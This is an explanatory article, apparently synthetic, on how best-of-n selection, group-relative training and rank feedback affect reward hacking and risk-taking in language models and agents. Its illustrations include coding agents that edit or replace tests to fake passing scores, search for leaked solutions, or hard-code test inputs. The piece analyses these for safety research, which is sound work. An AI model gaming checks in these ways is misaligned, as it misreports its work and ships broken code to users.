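# Selecting among parallel model samples by relative score: effects on reward hacking and risk-taking

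## Three ways that ranking samples can change behaviour

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model given the same prompt twice usually produces two different answers. Developers can draw several outputs for one prompt, score them and keep the highest scorer, or train the model to produce more outputs like it. Both practices can improve measured performance. But if the scoring has a flaw, an output can rank first by exploiting it, which is called reward hacking. And if only first place counts, a risky attempt can be more likely to win than a steady one. The amount of reward hacking and risk-taking depends on whether the ranking affects the choice of output, the model itself, or what the model knows while it works.

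### Eight attempts at one bug

A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to fix a bug in how a software library reads dates. She runs the agent eight times, each time on a fresh copy of the code and with no access to the other runs. She then runs the library's 40 tests on each copy and keeps the copy that passes the most. The figures below are made up for illustration.

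| Attempt | What the agent did | Tests passed | Bug fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Small patches that cover some of the faulty cases | 37, 37, 38 | Partly |
| D | A small patch that covers all of them | 39 | Yes |
| E | Gave up and changed nothing | 34 | No |
| F | Edited the six failing tests so that they accept the wrong dates | 40 | No |
| G | Threw out the date code and wrote it afresh, breaking other features | 11 | No |
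| H | Replaced the test program with one meant to report 40 passes, which crashed | 0 | No |

Each attempt is a *sample*, which is one output or agent run drawn from a model on a given prompt or task. The samples come from a *policy*, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this in statistical terms, with the prompt x as a covariate and the response y as a draw from the conditional distribution π(y | x). All eight attempts come from the same π and differ only by chance. Together they form a *group*, the set of samples for one prompt that the developer compares with each other.

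Her procedure is *best-of-n*, with n = 8. She draws y₁, …, yₙ from π(· | x), gives each a score r(x, yᵢ), and keeps the one with the highest score.

She scores each attempt by the number of tests it passes, which is the *proxy reward*. This only approximates the *true reward*, the quality she wants, which here is the correctness of the fix. In the table, attempt F won without fixing anything. Attempt D fixed the bug but scored lower because one of the 40 tests still checks for an old, wrong date.

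Real developers cannot observe the true reward shown in the last column of the table. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization that developers approximate in practice with separately written tests or expert review, which are also imperfect. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) use one such approximation in *SpecBench*. Their coding agents can see one set of tests while they work, and a second, hidden set checks whether the same features also work in combination. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

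### A hack is not the same thing as a gamble

A *reward hack*, or exploit, is an output that gets a high proxy reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. Attempt F, for example, exploited the fact that the developer ran the tests from the agent's own copy, where the agent could edit them. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists changing or deleting tests among the known hacks of coding tasks, along with treating the test inputs as special cases and exiting early with a success status. Zhao and colleagues found an elaborate hack in which a 2,900-line "compiler" was really a lookup table of memorised test inputs.

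The definition is less clear at the edges. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measure also includes code whose features work individually but fail together. An agent that writes such code may have cheated, or it may have finished only part of the task and stopped when the visible tests passed. Pass rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, so readers should check which of them a reported "hacking rate" counts.

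*Risk-taking* means choosing an action with a wider spread of outcomes, or a higher chance of a bad one, when a safer action is available. Attempt G is risk-taking because the agent threw out working code when a small patch was available, as A to D show. But G is not a hack, because if the new code had worked, it would have passed the tests by doing the task, and the developer would have had good reason to keep it.

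Attempt H replaced the test program, which is an attack on the scoring. It was also a gamble, because the replacement would give either 40 passes or none.

Cheating can be the cautious choice if only the score is considered. Editing six tests was almost certain to produce a score of 40, and no honest attempt in the group had such a safe route to it. The danger in F comes after the developer releases a library that still misreads dates despite its perfect test report. Any claim that a model "takes more risks" therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the spread in the score, the quality of the work, or the damage it may do, since an action can be safe on one of these and reckless on another.

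### Selection, training, information

Ranking the eight attempts can lead to more hacks or more gambles by three separate routes.

The *selection effect* is a change in the outputs that the developer keeps (F, in the example), while the policy stays the same. Wahi points out that best-of-n can only return something the model had already sampled, and that a single round of it can exploit a faulty scorer without any learning. Selection changes how often the exploit reaches the user. Suppose that the *base rate* of test-editing, the share of single, unselected samples that show it, is 5%, and that an attempt with edited tests always ranks first. Then the chance that at least one of eight attempts has edited tests, and so that the developer keeps such an attempt, is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. She receives a cheat almost seven times as often as she would with single samples, even though the agent's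 rate of cheating per attempt is still 5%.

The *training effect* is a change in the policy caused by training on relative scores. Here the developer also uses the eight scores to adjust the model, so that outputs like F become more probable and outputs like G and H less so. When she later runs the agent just once, without ranking, it is more likely to edit the tests. The most common method of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each sample's score with the mean score of its group.

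*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes 500 steps of GRPO on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,461 programming-contest problems. The reward came mainly from a leaky evaluator, which a program can pass without solving the problem. A strict evaluator ran alongside for auditing only and did not affect training. If the leaky pass rate rises faster than the strict one, the policy has learned to exploit the leak. The experimenters also helped the models find hacks, either by describing the testing mechanisms in the prompt or by first training the models on synthetic documents about them. This help matters because training on sampled outputs can only reward a hack that appears in some sample.

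The *information effect* is a change in a model's behaviour caused by what it is told about its rank or the selection rule. Suppose that, halfway through the task, the developer tells one agent that seven other agents are working on the same bug and that it is in seventh place. The agent then drops its careful patch and starts rewriting. Its behaviour has changed before any selection has taken place and without any update to the model's parameters. Experiments on rank feedback test whether real models react this way.

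Wahi uses a similar classification, based on whether the developer changes the model's weights, the selection among outputs, or the prompt. His prompt category is broader than the information effect, because most prompt revisions add no information about rank. It does show how much changing the text can affect a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. In one production system he describes, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The model's precision at finding defects, which was its actual task, did not change.

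The three effects show up differently in tests. A selection effect disappears when the developer looks at all eight samples instead of the one she kept. A training effect remains even in a single run with no competitors. An information effect should go away when she removes the message, unless the model was also trained on runs that contained such messages. One system can easily have all three effects, in which case a high rate of hacks among the kept outputs doesn't show which is responsible.

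### Do lower-ranked samples take more risks?

This is the question people tend to ask first, and it has no single meaning.

In plain best-of-n, a sample's rank cannot affect what happens in that sample. The eight runs are independent, and ranks exist only after all of them have ended, so attempt G had no rank when its agent decided to throw out the date code. G's rank also depends on the other attempts. It came seventh in this group, but the same code with the same 11 passes would come first against seven attempts that crashed.

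Rank can still correlate with risk-taking, because risk-taking affects rank. In the table, the two gambles, G and H, rank last because they failed. If G's rewrite had worked, G would have ranked near the top, and a developer looking at the same policy would have concluded that high-ranked samples take more risks. In general, a behaviour with a wide spread of scores will be over-represented at both ends of the ranking.

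Something earlier in the run may also produce the correlation by causing both the bad score and the bad behaviour, and this second explanation is easier to mistake for an effect of rank. Gui ran coding agents on 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in a sealed environment with the answers removed, and read the logs. The agents typically began with honest work. When that stalled, they searched for a leaked solution, first in the project's version history and then across the whole disk. These searches clustered on the hardest tasks. An agent that is stuck is likely to score badly and, on this evidence, more likely to try to get around the task. A study that compared low-ranked with high-ranked samples might then find more attempted cheating among the low-ranked ones even though no agent knew it was behind, because an agent can notice that it is stuck without any information about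 the others.

(A prompt can announce a contest before the start, and earlier training may have taught the model to expect one. Either could change how the agents behave. But it would act on all eight attempts alike, the eventual winner included, so it is not an effect of any one sample's rank.)

Under training, a sample's low rank does have an effect, but on later samples. Attempt G itself doesn't change, but its poor score makes similar rewrites less likely the next time the developer runs the model, and F's perfect score makes edited tests more likely. The question is therefore whether, after many rounds of rewarding the top of each group and penalising the bottom, the policy produces riskier samples than it did before training. To answer it, the developer has to compare single samples from the two versions of the model, rather than rank the samples within one group.

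With interim feedback, a low rank can change how an agent behaves in the rest of the same run. Suppose that agents report their test counts after an hour and each then learns its rank. An agent with 34 passes that learns a rival has 38 may take more risks in its remaining decisions, as a team losing late in a match might. Of the three ways, this is the only one in which a sample could literally take a risk because it was behind. Comparing agents that are behind with those that are ahead would not be enough to show this, since the ones behind are usually also the ones that are stuck. A developer would need to vary what she tells agents about their rank independently of how they are doing.

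### Where developers select in this way

Reranking answers is the simplest use. A model writes several responses, a reward model (a second model trained to predict human preferences) scores them, and the user sees the top one. Liu and colleagues note that this method is simple and requires no further training, but warn that if the reward model is flawed, picking the top-scoring response can exploit those flaws. Only the selection effect can arise within a single round of reranking.

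Running coding agents in parallel is a commercial example of the eight-attempt case. *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, the release notes for version 2.0 of the code editor Cursor, describes running up to eight agents on a single prompt, each in an isolated copy of the code. Version 2.2 added an automatic judge that picks a winner only after every agent has finished, so no agent can adjust to its ranking. *Codex CLI features*, the manual for a rival tool from OpenAI, describes a best-of-n setting with up to four attempts.

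Selection of this kind can improve results substantively. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported an average score of 77.2% for single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems. With several parallel attempts, the score rose to 82.0%. Anthropic discarded the patches that broke visible tests, then used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The selection did not use the benchmark's hidden tests, so the 4.8-point gain reflects more than the scoring model's own preferences.

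Reinforcement learning on groups of samples produces the training effect. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 use GRPO in settings where a program can check each answer and the reward often depends only on whether the answer is right.

The last use is search that builds on earlier winners, which fits the three effects least well. Zhao and colleagues tested two such programs. AIDE repeatedly picks the most promising version of the code so far and has an agent extend it, while Autoresearch makes a single chain of revisions and keeps the best version so far. An agent inside AIDE sees the versions that led to its starting point but not the discarded alternatives. Nobody updates the agent's weights or needs to tell it a rank, but the samples are no longer independent, because each one starts from code that won an earlier comparison. If attempt F wins, the next agent starts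 with a library whose tests already accept the wrong dates.

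## Why keeping the top score favours overrated outputs

Best-of-n can raise or lower the rate at which reward hacks reach the user, and both the direction and size of the change depend on where the hacks rank among the samples. A hack that scores above every honest answer can reach the user at many times its base rate, while a hack with a middling score almost never does.

### How selection reweights outputs

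For a given prompt, the *quantile* F of an output is the probability that a single sample from the model scores no higher than it does, so an output at F = 0.9 scores higher than about 90% of samples. We assume for now that there are no ties.

To win, an output at quantile F must appear among the n samples, and the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The samples are independent, so the others all score lower with probability Fⁿ⁻¹. The output can appear in any of n places. The developer therefore keeps it with

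n · Fⁿ⁻¹

times the probability that the model gives it in a single sample. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the same expression for the distribution of the winner's quantile. Since F cannot exceed 1, the multiplier never exceeds n.

| Quantile of the output | Multiplier at n = 4 | at n = 16 | at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
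| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.56 | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.003 |
| 0.95 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 13.8 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 91 |

An output gains from selection only if its multiplier is above 1, which requires F to be greater than n^(−1/(n−1)). That threshold rises from 0.63 for n = 4 to 0.83 for n = 16 and 0.95 for n = 100, so a smaller part of the ranking benefits as the developer draws more samples.

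In the row for 0.90, a hack at that quantile is 3.3 times as common after best-of-16 selection. Its share peaks at n = 9 or 10 and has practically vanished by n = 100. A developer who measured only this hack might conclude that drawing more samples had solved the problem, when a different hack with a higher score had replaced it.

Different outputs can have the same test count. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular output when the number of possible outputs is finite. It is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the probability that a sample scores no higher than that output and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The paper assumes that every output has a different score, but the formula also gives the combined probability of a group of tied outputs.

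Under selection, a hack that only ties with the best honest work is much less of a problem than one that outscores it. In the earlier example, the 5% of attempts that edited the tests always ranked first, and the developer received one about 34% of the time with eight attempts. Suppose another 20% of attempts fix the bug and pass all 40 tests, tying with the hacks. At least one perfect score then appears in 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, of groups of eight. If she breaks ties at random, a fifth of those winners are hacks, so she receives a hack 18% of the time. This share cannot rise above 20%, however many attempts she runs.

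### A rare hack that always wins

The worst case is a hack that scores higher than every honest answer, as the edited tests did in the earlier example. If each sample is a hack with probability p, the output kept from n samples is a hack with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that is 15% at n = 16, 50% at n = 69 and 63% at n = 100.

A hack that also appears in 1% of single samples but scores lower is selected much less often. If its scores fall between quantiles 0.90 and 0.91, the formula for a block gives a selection probability of 0.91ⁿ − 0.90ⁿ, which is 3.6% at n = 16 and about 0.005% at n = 100. At n = 100, a developer would therefore almost never receive this hack but would receive the higher-scoring one most of the time.

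So a developer cannot predict the effect of selection from the base rate alone. She also needs to know how the scorer ranks the hack against honest work, and she may not have seen the hack at all. If 1% of samples contain it, a trial of 100 single samples has a 37% chance of missing it. She could then release a best-of-16 system that delivers a hack in about one answer in seven, if the scorer ranks the hack above honest work.

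### The winner's curse

An output can also be overrated without any hack. Suppose eight answers are equally good and the scorer adds a random error to each score. The answer with the highest error wins. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the winner's score is too high by 1.4 standard deviations on average, even though the scorer isn't biased towards any answer.

Khalaf and colleagues call this the *winner's curse*, a term from the study of auctions. When bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated it, so the winner tends to overpay.

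The usual case lies between pure luck and pure quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple version in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Of any lead that an output has in proxy reward, the part that reflects true reward is on average

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

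If true reward and scoring error both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 samples has an average score of 2.5 and an average true reward of 1.25. With 100 samples, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Half of the apparent gain is luck, so a developer who reports the winning score as the winner's quality will overstate the improvement by a factor of two. The other half is real, and the winner's average true reward continues to rise with the number of samples.

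This result shows that overrating need not cause harm. Independent normal noise makes selection less efficient than it looks, but it does not make the kept output worse than an ordinary sample. Some errors do not affect selection at all. In Wahi's example, a scorer overrates every output by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Drawing more samples causes harm only if the scorer's errors are concentrated among the outputs it ranks highest.

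### A limit on how far selection can go

Researchers often measure the strength of an optimization method by how far it moves the model's output distribution. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, one takes the natural logarithm of each output's multiplier and averages it over the outputs that the developer keeps. Among winners, log F averages −1/n, so with continuous scores

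KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This grows slowly with n, from 0.64 at n = 4 to 1.8 at n = 16, 3.6 at n = 100 and about 10 at n = 60,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact for language models, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most put all the probability on the better output, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when repeats among the n samples are very unlikely, which requires n²δ to be far below 1, where δ is the highest probability that the model gives to any single output. Long passages of free text usually meet this condition, but multiple-choice answers do not.

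Beirami and colleagues explain that developers want a low divergence because it implies that the model largely keeps its original capabilities. However, a bound on divergence is weak protection against hacking. In the example with a 1% hack, best-of-16 makes the hack 15 times as common while the divergence stays within 1.8. Wahi objects more generally that distance alone cannot rank methods by their vulnerability, because a small shift may concentrate on an exploit close to the model's normal behaviour, while a large one may lead to outputs that the scorer judges correctly.

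When the best of n samples is kept, a behaviour with base rate p appears in at most n·p of the kept outputs, no matter how bad the scorer is. If one sample in a million contains a particular hack, best-of-16 can return it at most 16 times in a million. Training does not automatically have a comparable cap, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already changed.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the scorer ranks the kept output above a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% at n = 16 and 99% at n = 100. In the 1% example, going from 16 to 100 samples raises this limit on apparent improvement by five percentage points, while the hack rate rises from 15% to 63%.

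### True reward can rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and called them "gold". They used this gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons. They then selected answers with the proxies and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

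As n increased, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss, and the peak comes at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it on a run up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fit. That makes it more credible than a form chosen after all the data were collected.

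Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so selection could go further before the true score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from selection and peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies followed a different curve, and both the gain and the loss took far more divergence to appear, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

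A more recent study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), suggests that the highest gold-reward gain grows slowly with extra training data. It varied the number of training comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and fitted this gain with a + b√(log M). Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

The calculation above implies that independent normal noise cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those for which the proxy predicted quality well. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the proxy learned to reward length. Strong selection would then pick answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

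The experiment's gold model is itself a reward model, so the study leaves out any gap between its scores and what people want. The researchers also doubted that their models could actively manipulate a scorer, and warned that their curves might stop holding once models could. Coding agents that edit their own tests are manipulating the scorer in this way. The rise and fall is well supported for learned reward models, but the formula for it may not apply to such agents.

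### When the decline must come

A made-up example produces the same shape. Honest outputs fill the lower 99% of the ranking, each with a true reward equal to its quantile, and the top 1% are hacks with a true reward of 0. The output kept from n samples then has an average true reward of n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

| Samples drawn | Average quantile by score | Average true reward | Share of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
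| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 63% |

At first, extra samples mostly replace mediocre honest answers with good ones. Later, the best honest answer barely improves, and extra samples mostly raise the chance of selecting a hack. The best number of samples is about 1/√p, where p is the chance that any one sample is a hack. That is roughly 10 samples for a 1% hack and 100 for a hack that appears once in 10,000 samples.

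But the n with the highest average true reward is not the safest. The average peaks at n = 10, where one kept output in ten is a hack, compared with one in a hundred without selection. The table's averages also count a hack as worthless but not harmful. If hacks do damage, the best n is lower.

Khalaf and colleagues look for the general conditions behind such a peak. They assume independent samples and a bounded true reward, and they convert scores to quantiles, which changes nothing because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Let t(u) be the average true reward of outputs at quantile u. The expected true reward of the kept output is

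∫₀¹ t(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ shifts toward the top of the ranking, so the result depends increasingly on the highest-scoring outputs. Khalaf and colleagues derive four possible shapes from the slope of t(u) at the two ends.

| True reward at the bottom of the ranking | True reward at the top | Effect of increasing n |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with score | Rises with score | Steady improvement |
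| Rises with score | Falls with score | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | Steady decline |

Their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is stronger than this result. A decline at large n requires true reward to fall near the top of the ranking. A scorer whose errors are only independent normal noise does not meet that condition. Even when a decline must eventually come, it may begin only at an n too large to use in practice, or it may begin before n = 1, so that the second sample already does harm.

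The curve can turn more than once, contrary to the theorem's further claim that it turns at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose that true reward is 1 in the bottom tenth of the ranking and between quantiles 0.99 and 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The average true reward falls from 0.109 for a single sample to 0.028 at n = 2, rises to 0.54 at n = 100 and falls to 0.37 at n = 1,000. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The claim does hold if t(u) turns at most once along the ranking, but there is no particular reason to expect that when there are several hacks at different score levels. A developer who sees true reward improving at n = 100 may therefore find that it is no longer improving at n = 1,000.

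For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct sample with the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong answer more than half the time. At large n, the result depends only on whether correct or wrong answers dominate among the extremely high scores.

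If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, the harmful case arises when correct answers have the higher mean (μc > μw) but wrong answers have the wider spread (σw > σc). Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

The crossover n* is very sensitive to the spread of scores for wrong answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation for correct answers is 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, but about 3,000 when it is 1.25. This estimate gives a rough scale rather than the exact best n, and it depends on the tails of the two distributions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that gold rewards for individual prompts often depart from a normal distribution in the tails, so proxy scores may well do so too.

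The argument does not depend on normal distributions, though, and it matters in practice because developers commonly test a reward model by how often it picks the better of two ordinary answers. By the reasoning of Yano and colleagues, that accuracy predicts whether a second sample will help. A scorer with excellent accuracy on this test can still fail when choosing among 1,000 samples.

### The dispute over well-tuned best-of-n

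Nobody in this literature disputes that best-of-n can get worse at large n, but researchers disagree about whether it is a good method when the developer chooses n well.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that keeping the top-scoring sample can fall short. They measure *regret*, the expected true reward of some better policy (the comparator) minus that of the kept output. They assume the scorer's average squared error, ε², is small on ordinary samples from the model. Their result also depends on *coverage*, or how readily the model produces the answers the comparator would give.

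Coverage comes in two versions. For each answer, one divides the comparator's probability by the model's. Average coverage takes the mean of this ratio over the comparator's answers, and uniform coverage takes its largest value. Suppose that the comparator gives a brilliant answer 1% of the time and the model gives it once in a million samples, while the two behave alike otherwise. The ratio for that answer is 10,000, so uniform coverage is 10,000, but average coverage is only about 101. (Despite the name, a lower number is better.)

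With average coverage C and rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues show that the regret of best-of-n, once n is large enough relative to C, is at most about

C/n + √(n·ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. C/n is the cost of not having drawn a good enough answer, and it shrinks with more samples. √(n·ε²) is the cost of the scorer's mistakes. It grows because selection can make an output up to n times as common as before, including outputs that the scorer badly overrates.

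In the made-up case with a 1% hack, the scorer overrates 1% of outputs by nearly 1, so ε² is about 0.01. The mistake term is then 0.4 at n = 16 and 1 at n = 100. A term of 1 covers the whole range of rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing at n = 100. The actual overrating is 0.15 at n = 16 and 0.63 at n = 100. The bound allows for errors in the worst possible places, and most scorers will do somewhat better.

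However, Huang and colleagues construct problems in which regret does grow like √(n·ε²). They also show that, under average coverage, even the best choice of n can leave a regret of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. Ignoring constants, these regrets are 0.01 and 0.001 when ε = 0.001. Huang and colleagues reach the better rate with a "pessimistic" selection rule that discounts high scores on unlikely outputs. Plain best-of-n comes close to this rate only if uniform coverage is good.

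These results describe what can happen for some combination of model, scorer and true reward. Huang and colleagues note that squared error may be a conservative measure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) goes further and builds a method on the premise that real reward models need not err in the worst possible way.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N by measuring success differently. Block also co-wrote the paper they are answering. They replace expected true reward with the *win rate*, the probability that the kept output has a higher true reward than a fresh sample from the original model, with ties counted as half. They also replace squared error with *pairwise error*, which is how often the scorer and the true reward rank two ordinary samples differently.

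The case for pairwise error is strong. If a developer doubles every score, best-of-n keeps the same outputs, but the squared error can change greatly. Most reward models also learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so there may be no "true" numerical reward for them to match.

Under these definitions, the regret of best-of-n is at most about n times the pairwise error, plus a term for the part of the comparator's behaviour that n samples are unlikely to reach. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method that works from samples and scores can improve on a well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. A large n is still dangerous because the first term grows with n. In the 1% example, the pairwise error is about 2%, so that term reaches 1 at n = 50.

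The two results are compatible. They differ because expected reward depends on how much better one answer is than another, and the win rate does not. Suppose one sample in 1,000 has a true reward of 1 and all the others score around 0.1. A method that always finds the exceptional answer gets about ten times the expected reward of one that always returns the best ordinary answer, but their win rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The hard cases that Huang and colleagues construct depend on such rare outputs, as Sriraman and Block point out, and these outputs barely affect the win rate.

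The appropriate measure depends on the use. The win rate is a sensible choice for a chat assistant whose developers compare it with rivals by asking people which answer they prefer. Its weakness for reward hacking is that a slightly worse answer and an answer that wipes a database each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward, so their optimality result should do little to reassure a developer worried about rare and serious damage.

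When the true reward depends only on whether an answer is right, expected reward and win rate are equivalent, and both analyses support best-of-n with a well-chosen n. This applies to the coding example if all that matters is whether the agent fixed the bug. But choosing n is difficult. Huang and colleagues observe that a developer may have no way to know at what n the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt. In the simple case above, the best n was about 1/√p, where p is the base rate of a hack that the developer may not have discovered yet.

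## What experiments find as more samples are drawn, and what softer selection changes

In experiments that vary the number of samples, n, with the model fixed, drawing more samples usually raises the winning score but often eventually lowers true quality. How soon and how far quality falls depends on the scorer. With one learned reward model, accuracy on a set of reasoning questions fell from a peak of 17% to below 2% at n = 512. Coding agents solved more tasks, with no clear rise in cheating, when a strong language model chose among four or eight commands. Softer selection rules, which do not always take the top score, can recover some of the lost quality, but most have a setting that the developer must tune.

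### Learned scorers on questions with known answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* reports results for plain best-of-n on questions where the true reward is whether the answer is right. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, answered each question up to 512 times, and an open reward model called OASST selected one of the answers. On GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder problems of MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, which tests reasoning outside mathematics.

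The reward model tended to give high scores to long, detailed answers whether or not they were right. On one GSM8K question, its top answer out of 1,000 was a wrong solution in numbered steps. On another, it ranked a short correct answer 976th. Huang and colleagues found the same rise and fall on GSM8K when OASST chose among answers from several other language models.

True reward can fall from the start as more samples are drawn, without rising first. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on the preferences of AlpacaRM, an established reward model whose scores they treated as the true reward. They then selected among stored answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, with 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell. Where the proxy was at odds with the true reward throughout, any selection by proxy score lowered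 true reward, so the best policy was to take one sample at random.

### A robot arm with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-n to robot control. It used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the model proposed between 1 and 75 short movements. A physics simulator predicted the next five control steps for each movement and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring movement and then chose again.

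The robot was also simulated, which let the researchers control the scorer's mistakes. They planted one of three errors in the scoring simulator: random errors of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. They measured true quality by *safe completion*, finishing the task without breaking a safety constraint such as not touching a simulated human hand.

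| Over all 60 tasks | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty simulator | 75 candidates, accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Episodes with a violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

On average, drawing more candidates still helped a little, but the planted errors removed about half of the robot's possible gain in task success and four-fifths of its possible gain in safety.

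The reversals appear in particular groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with the arm modelled as too responsive, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. A larger run with 18 repetitions per task showed a similar drop, from 77% to 64%. But Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these groups after seeing the results, and some other curves fell and then recovered. The predicted reward in this group also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so the group does not meet their clearest test for reward hacking, which requires the predicted reward to rise while the real one does not. A frying-pan task does meet that test, because its predicted reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between 5 and 75 candidates while the real reward of the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

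Better evidence comes from single decisions. Khattar and colleagues distinguish two reasons an unsafe movement gets chosen: its progress score outweighed the penalty for a violation the simulator predicted, or the simulator wrongly predicted that it was safe. Only the second is a scoring error. To isolate it, they took saved decisions with noisy object positions, discarded every movement with a predicted violation and chose the highest-scoring of the rest. The number of decisions that still ended in an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

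Part of that rise may come from how the researchers counted. With 5 candidates, no movement looked safe at 268 decisions, and they left those decisions out. With 75 candidates they left out none, so the larger count includes decisions that were probably more dangerous. The counts for the two errors in the arm's response don't have this problem, and they also rose with the number of candidates, from 17 to 50 wrongly cleared movements for one error and from 16 to 42 for the other. A safety filter that relies on the same simulator can't catch these movements, because they look safe in that simulator.

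### Coding agents that choose one command at a time

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports much more reassuring results. At each turn of a run, a generator model proposes four or eight candidate commands. A more capable selector model reads them along with the history of the run and picks the one it judges most likely to make genuine progress. Only that command runs. The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as repairing a compiler or setting up a web server, with four attempts at each task. True quality here means passing the benchmark's tests.

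| Generator | No selection | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

These pass rates are averages over two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The gain took 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens.

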